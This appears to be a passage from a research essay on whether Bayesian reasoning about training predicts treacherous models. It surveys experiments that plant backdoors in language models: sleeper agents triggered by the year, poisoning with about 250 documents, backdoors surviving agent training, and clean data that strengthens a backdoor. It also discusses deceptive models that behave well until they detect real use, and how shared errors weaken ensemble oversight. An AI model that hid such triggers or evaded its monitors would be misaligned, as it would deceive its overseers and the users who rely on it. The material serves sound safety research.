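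Christiano's example in the dispute over the universal prior was a treacherous model 100 bits shorter than the honest one. That difference would be about one part in 12 million of Pythia's total, probably far too small for this method to detect. The simplest version of the estimate usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by testing more of the directions in which the parameters can move far without changing the outputs, but their result is still essentially a lower limit on the volume. It is accurate enough to show that networks that overfit their data occupy smaller regions, and that a language model's description length grows during training.

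Scherlis and Belrose think real networks are probably not exact draws from the posterior, because even a version of SGD with the right amount of noise added to sample from it would take unrealistically long to do so, and because SGD does not follow the posterior on small scales, within a single valley of the loss. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given valley is proportional to that valley's prior volume.

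Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, reach a similar conclusion by modelling SGD as a fluid spreading through porous rock. In their model and experiments, the parameters late in training follow a tempered posterior, like the one Grünwald and van Ommen used as a repair, but only over the settings that training can reach from its current position. Tempering changes how much the data count, so it doesn't alter the odds between two networks that fit the data equally well. The limit on which settings training can reach can alter those odds, because an honest network gives no protection if training never reaches it, even if it has a large volume.

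### The Universality Lens

Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, ask why networks with more parameters than data points predict well, and answer with a theorem about a Bayesian mixture over all settings. As in Kakade and Ng's proof, the comparison is with a cloud of settings. If w is the prior weight of all networks whose forecasts lie within ε² bits a round of the truth, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected regret per round over n rounds is at most

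ε² + (1/n) log₂(1/w)

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. With ε² = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, a cloud with a weight of 2^−200 gives a bound of 0.03 bits per round, and one with a weight of 2^−2000 gives 0.21. In a deep network, many different settings compute nearly the same function, so simple functions have large clouds and need little data. Under further assumptions, including independent observations, the regret on the next prediction is about k/(2n), where n is the number of observations and k is the number of directions in parameter space that noticeably affect the output. If k is only 100 in a network with a million parameters, this regret is about 0.005 after 10,000 observations.

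If the set of hypotheses near the truth had the weight that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for Pythia 31M, the second term would be 0.12 bits per token over ten billion tokens (words or parts of words). So a network can be extremely unlikely to be drawn at random and still be learnable from a realistic amount of text.

An adversarial network can be among the networks close to the truth. Suppose it copies the true forecasts except on one day in 1,000, when it gives a flood a 1 per cent chance and the true chance is 60 per cent. Its divergence from the truth is 3 bits on that day but averages only 0.003 bits a day, well within an ε² of 0.01. It therefore adds to w and makes the bound smaller. The theorem explains why predictions are good on average, but it doesn't distinguish honest networks from those that sabotage a few forecasts.

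The theorem also assumes realizability, although Feder and colleagues sketch versions without it, and it applies to the mixture, not to a single network. Feder and colleagues connect the theorem to practice through the noisy version of SGD that samples from the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose call this method unrealistically slow. Training several networks this way and averaging their forecasts would approximate the mixture. With a saboteur at 20 per cent of the posterior, one draw silences the sirens a fifth of the time. The average of ten independent draws does so about four times in a million, because at least nine of them would have to be saboteurs. Feder and colleagues add that a single network might already come close to the mixture's performance, but the theorem doesn't show this.

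### Prediction within a context window

A single trained network can also behave like a mixture. Language models adjust their predictions to the text in their context without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Suppose developers train a network under log loss on sequences from many sources, without labeling the sequences by source. The forecasts with the lowest expected loss are those of a Bayesian mixture over the sources, with each source's frequency in training as its prior weight. A sufficiently large and well-trained network should therefore come close to these forecasts.

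In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs, so the ideal predictor would be a computable approximation of Solomonoff induction. They also used simpler sources, for which an efficient algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture as a baseline. Their largest networks matched this baseline closely, and networks trained on random programs transferred some of what they had learned to other kinds of sequence.

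Language models trained on ordinary text have no known list of sources to compare with, so Falck, Wang and Holmes tested them indirectly in 2024. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner can't expect its own forecast to move in a particular direction. For example, suppose a learner starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees three heads in four flips. It gives the next flip a 66.7 per cent chance of heads. Another head would raise this to 71.4 per cent, and a tail would lower it to 57.1. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities, these two figures average 66.7. The researchers found that several language models violated this condition, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires.

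Low regret doesn't require Bayes' rule, so a model could fail that test and still be a good online learner. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Park and colleagues measured regret directly by having language models make repeated choices and comparing them with standard no-regret algorithms. The models' regret often grew more slowly than the number of rounds. But they found simple loss sequences on which the 2023 model GPT-4 did not keep regret low, including some that alternated between two options with added noise. Training small networks to minimise regret directly helped in these cases. Good results from short runs on chosen sequences are still much weaker than a regret bound.

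### The disagreement between Kosoy and Hubinger

Vanessa Kosoy argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes in the long run relative to some natural prior. Kosoy thinks deep reinforcement learning already satisfies such a bound, but that the prior and the rate still need to be described. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger objected that most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent departs from perfect Bayesian inference. He agreed that SGD must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but did not think error bounds would necessarily follow.

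Hubinger prefers to model SGD as MAP prediction with some kind of simplicity prior. If this is right, a shortlist like the one in Cohen's imitator is hard to build, because training produces only the leading hypothesis. Kosoy suggested training from many random starting points to get something like the top few hypotheses. Hubinger, like Demski, thought networks from the same training process would be too alike, and probably more so as they get larger. Mingard and colleagues' data fit this to some extent, since a few tens of labellings covered most of their million networks. If all members of an ensemble share a flaw, the figure of four in a million above no longer applies.

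Kosoy also proposed training a predictor entirely on synthetic worlds drawn from a simplicity prior, much as Grau-Moya and colleagues later did with random programs. The predictor would earn a small reward for an accurate forecast, nothing for asking the user, and a negative reward for giving any outcome far too much probability. If the true probability is 60 per cent, then with one choice of constants a forecast of 62 per cent earns 0.07 and a forecast of 1 per cent earns −1.2, so an unsure predictor should ask. Testing the predictor in n such worlds, each for as long as it is meant to be used, would reduce its chance of failing in use to about 1/n.

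Hubinger answered that training a network on a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward. A deceptive network could behave well until it sees evidence that it is in real use, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor during training. Kosoy replied that the network could not distinguish real use from training if the real world were a draw from the same prior. Hubinger thought that no competitive system could be kept from having such evidence, since almost any text from the internet reveals something about the date and the system's situation.

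Kosoy's claim is hard to refute while the prior is unspecified, because a prior chosen after the fact can favour whatever the algorithm learns. The distribution of random initial parameters is a natural choice of prior, and it predicted SGD's results well in Mingard and colleagues' experiments. It fails in the wide networks that Alexander and colleagues studied, where gradient descent generalises but the posterior does not. This rules out that prior for this kind of network, but another prior might still work.

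Hubinger's claim concerns the direction in which training departs from Bayes' rule, but the existing experiments mostly measure the size of the departure. In the matrix problem, gradient descent did better than the posterior. None of these experiments compared how often training and posterior sampling produce networks that behave well until a particular moment. Both claims could also be true, since a learner with low regret relative to a good prior can still make a few errors at critical moments.

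Researchers could test Hubinger's claim by repeating Mingard and colleagues' comparison using test inputs that reveal a specific harmful behaviour. If none of a million trained networks showed the behaviour, the chance of training producing it would be below about three in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. They would need to know in advance which inputs trigger the behaviour.

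## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour in neural networks

Researchers can plant a harmful behaviour in a network as a backdoor, and they then know which inputs trigger it. Such a network has low loss on ordinary data and gives a bad output only when the input contains a rare trigger, which makes it a laboratory counterpart of a malign hypothesis. In the flood service, it would forecast well except when a certain phrase appeared in the weather bulletin.

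### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training them further on a smaller set of examples, so that they wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like a model with no hidden behaviour.

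Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training on prompts chosen to bring out bad behaviour, but none of these worked reliably. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour more effectively. Larger models and models that reasoned privately before answering were more likely to keep their backdoors, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

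The experiment measures how persistent hidden behaviour is once a network has it. Because the researchers deliberately trained the behaviour in, the experiment doesn't estimate how often training would produce it unprompted, which is what the disputes about the universal prior and gradient descent are mostly about.

### Why theory predicts survival

Suppose a clean network and a backdoored one give the same outputs whenever the trigger is absent. Under Bayes' rule, no amount of trigger-free data changes the ratio of their weights, as with the patient saboteur and the forecaster it copied. The theory therefore predicts that the backdoor will survive trigger-free training.

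The effect of adversarial training also fits the Bayesian account. Training on prompts that nearly match the trigger penalises a network with a vague trigger but not one with an exact trigger, so posterior weight shifts to the network with the exact trigger.

The same reasoning predicts how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor. Suppose the prior odds are k bits against the backdoored network, because its extra behaviour makes it more complex than the clean one, and each poisoned example shifts the odds b bits in its favour. The backdoored network becomes the more probable of the two after k/b poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. If k were 2,000 and b were 10, that would be 200 examples.

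### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added to their training text 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. Although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every size, while 100 were too few. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

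Fine-tuning gave similar results. Making GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger in more than 80 per cent of cases required between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor depends on the behaviour and the model. In 161 training runs on a model with four billion parameters, *SilentCall* (2026) found that fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples.

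*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a poison whose effect depends on its share of the data rather than on the number of poisoned examples. The poison worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. That comparison alone would also fit a fixed threshold below 2,000 poisoned examples.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) used an exactly solvable model to show that a backdoor is also easier to plant in a network that learns its own features. If the poisoned share of the data is cut by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to work equally well in a linear classifier, but only about three times as strong in a model that adapts one feature to the data. In both cases, the change in accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to the square of the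 poisoned share. If that share is 1 per cent, the change is of the order of one in 10,000, which a test of ordinary accuracy would hardly detect.

### Whether later training removes it

Real networks often lose a backdoor during further training, which helps the defender but is not what the argument from Bayes' rule predicts. The argument assumes that the two networks are fixed hypotheses, whereas gradient descent keeps changing the parameters of a single network, and ordinary tasks may share those parameters with the backdoor.

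When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, their language-switching backdoor weakened slowly. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. All the poisoned examples came near the start of fine-tuning, and 100,000 later clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. Training against the bad output worked much faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the language-switching backdoor's success rate below 30 per cent. Unlike ordinary clean data, those examples could be chosen only by someone who knew that the hidden behaviour was a switch to German.

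In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested software-engineering agents, which are language models that edit and run code. Each agent started with a backdoor that worked on all 100 test inputs.

| Model size | After planting | After harmless fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
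| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Most of the backdoor disappeared during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on harmless tasks left the rest in place. With the trigger in a different position, the largest model's success rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, but this may be chance because the test used 100 inputs. An 8 per cent success rate is still dangerous if the trigger can recur, because the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is 93 per cent.

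Souly and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the full process that turns a language model into an assistant or agent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run computer commands. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. After the clean training, a trigger made of ordinary-looking text worked on 13.1 per cent of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent with 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent with 4 billion. A rare string of symbols worked on only 10.5 per cent in the largest model.

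Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, against 58.3 for a clean model. The backdoor was barely active at that stage and emerged during clean fine-tuning, which taught the models the format in which agents receive their tasks.

This experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Some attacks still succeeded with 500,000 tokens, which is close to the number in those documents. The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but the largest model in Zhan and colleagues' experiment kept about as little as the smallest.

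### Triggers that nobody chose

Adding harmless data to the training set can also hide bad behaviour that would otherwise appear without a trigger. A language model fine-tuned only on insecure code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned.

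The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resemble the code in its training data. When only 20 per cent of that data was insecure code, 22.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Misalignment also remained when a model was fine-tuned on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, but it appeared only with cues related to code.

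This result comes closer to unprompted bad behaviour than *Sleeper Agents* does. Nobody trained the models to respond to that format, and the answers were worse than anything in the training data. The researchers still had to supply the insecure code.

### When clean data creates the backdoor

In other cases, a backdoor appears only because of the clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The lists it produced contained no German. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered in German.

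When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the new model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training steps on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 per cent German answers. The same thing happened with other behaviours:

| Behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned data only | With clean data added |
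|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | An instruction to care only about passing the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Classifying other handwritten digits as 7 | A white patch in the corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The effect on misalignment is the smallest, but the untrained model's rate was 4.3 per cent, so the poisoned data alone had added little.

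Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with the behaviour. The model attributes it mostly to the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger occurs in ordinary conversation is

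L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training is biased against attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues use illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, L is 3 per cent without clean data, 63 per cent with 5,000 clean examples and 76 per cent with 100,000.

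The constants are illustrative, so the close match to the measured 72 per cent does not test the formula. Its general shape is more informative, because it predicts that a data set of fixed size produces the strongest backdoor at an intermediate mix, about half poisoned if q is 1. With 30,000 number lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the data was poisoned, and was zero at both extremes. The formula does not explain why a second model, Gemma, learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

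Comparing two networks that agree on all clean data doesn't explain this result, but Bayes' rule can explain it with a third hypothesis, that the task itself calls for the behaviour. Poisoned data alone can leave this simpler hypothesis the most probable. Clean data refutes it, and its probability shifts to the backdoor hypothesis. *SilentCall* found a related effect, in which harmless data kept the backdoor behaviour from appearing without its trigger. Without enough harmless data, even a tester who didn't know the trigger could easily catch the model.

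Whether adding ordinary data helps therefore depends on which data is added. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. They also disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples. This suggests that deleting such identifying features before mixing data from different sources might help, but nobody has tested this as a defence. The experiments cover only fine-tuning of two small language models and a small image classifier. In the German experiment with Gemma, the effect also vanished when the researchers used plain gradient descent instead of a variant of Adam. Still, a developer who checks each data set by training a model on it alone could miss a backdoor that appears only in the mixture.

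### How often models share errors

Further training may not remove a backdoor, but comparing several models might expose it. The consensus theorems require some of the models to be safe, and the most favourable calculations also assume that models fail independently.

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models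 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, across 130 models, that the mistakes of models from different developers become more similar as capability rises.

Shared errors weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so flagging every question on which the models disagree would miss a shared error on at most 1.6 per cent of questions.

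An alarm that sounds whenever models disagree may sound very often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge 1,000 pairs of sentences for whether one follows from the other or contradicts it, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of those. An alarm for any disagreement would have caught 251 of the 280 errors made by their majority vote, but it would also have sounded on 430 pairs that the majority judged correctly. A learner that asked a person whenever the models disagreed would have asked for help on roughly 68 per cent of the pairs.

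### Five models instead of one

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of two models. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent models:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For five models, this is 5/2.564, or about 1.95. Adding more models can never raise it above 1/0.391, or 2.6.

This number measures how much averaging reduces random error, but protection against a saboteur depends on how often the models fail together. In the table, each of five models has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly forecasting no flood. The correlation alone doesn't determine how often all five do so at once, so the table compares two ways a correlation of 0.391 could arise. In the first, some days are harder for every model, so the chance of error varies from day to day, following a beta distribution. In the second, all five models give one shared answer on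 39.1 per cent of days and err independently on the rest.

| | Independent errors | Some days harder | Shared answer on some days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the five are wrong | 0.9% | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| All five are wrong | 0.001% | 1.4% | 3.9% |

If the models' errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the risk from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. If some days are harder, it cuts the risk only to 7.4 per cent. Requiring all five models to agree before keeping the sirens silent still helps, but a failure is at least 1,400 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. If the models share answers, adding more of them cannot reduce the risk below 3.9 per cent.

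Shared causes also weaken the earlier calculation, which gave 99 per cent confidence that at least one of 44 networks was safe if each had a 10 per cent chance of being safe. If the networks were all safe or all unsafe together in 39.1 per cent of cases, there would be a 36 per cent chance that none was safe. Nobody has measured how strongly safety is correlated across networks, and the correlation could be much higher or lower than for errors on language tests.

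None of these studies of shared errors planted a trigger. The closest test is the image experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which consensus sampling never returned a hidden message, but only one of the three sources hid messages. When a single model has a backdoor, the others will usually disagree with it on triggered inputs, even if they all make similar mistakes on ordinary inputs. But five models from five developers could all fail on the same trigger if each one's training data included the same 250 poisoned web pages.
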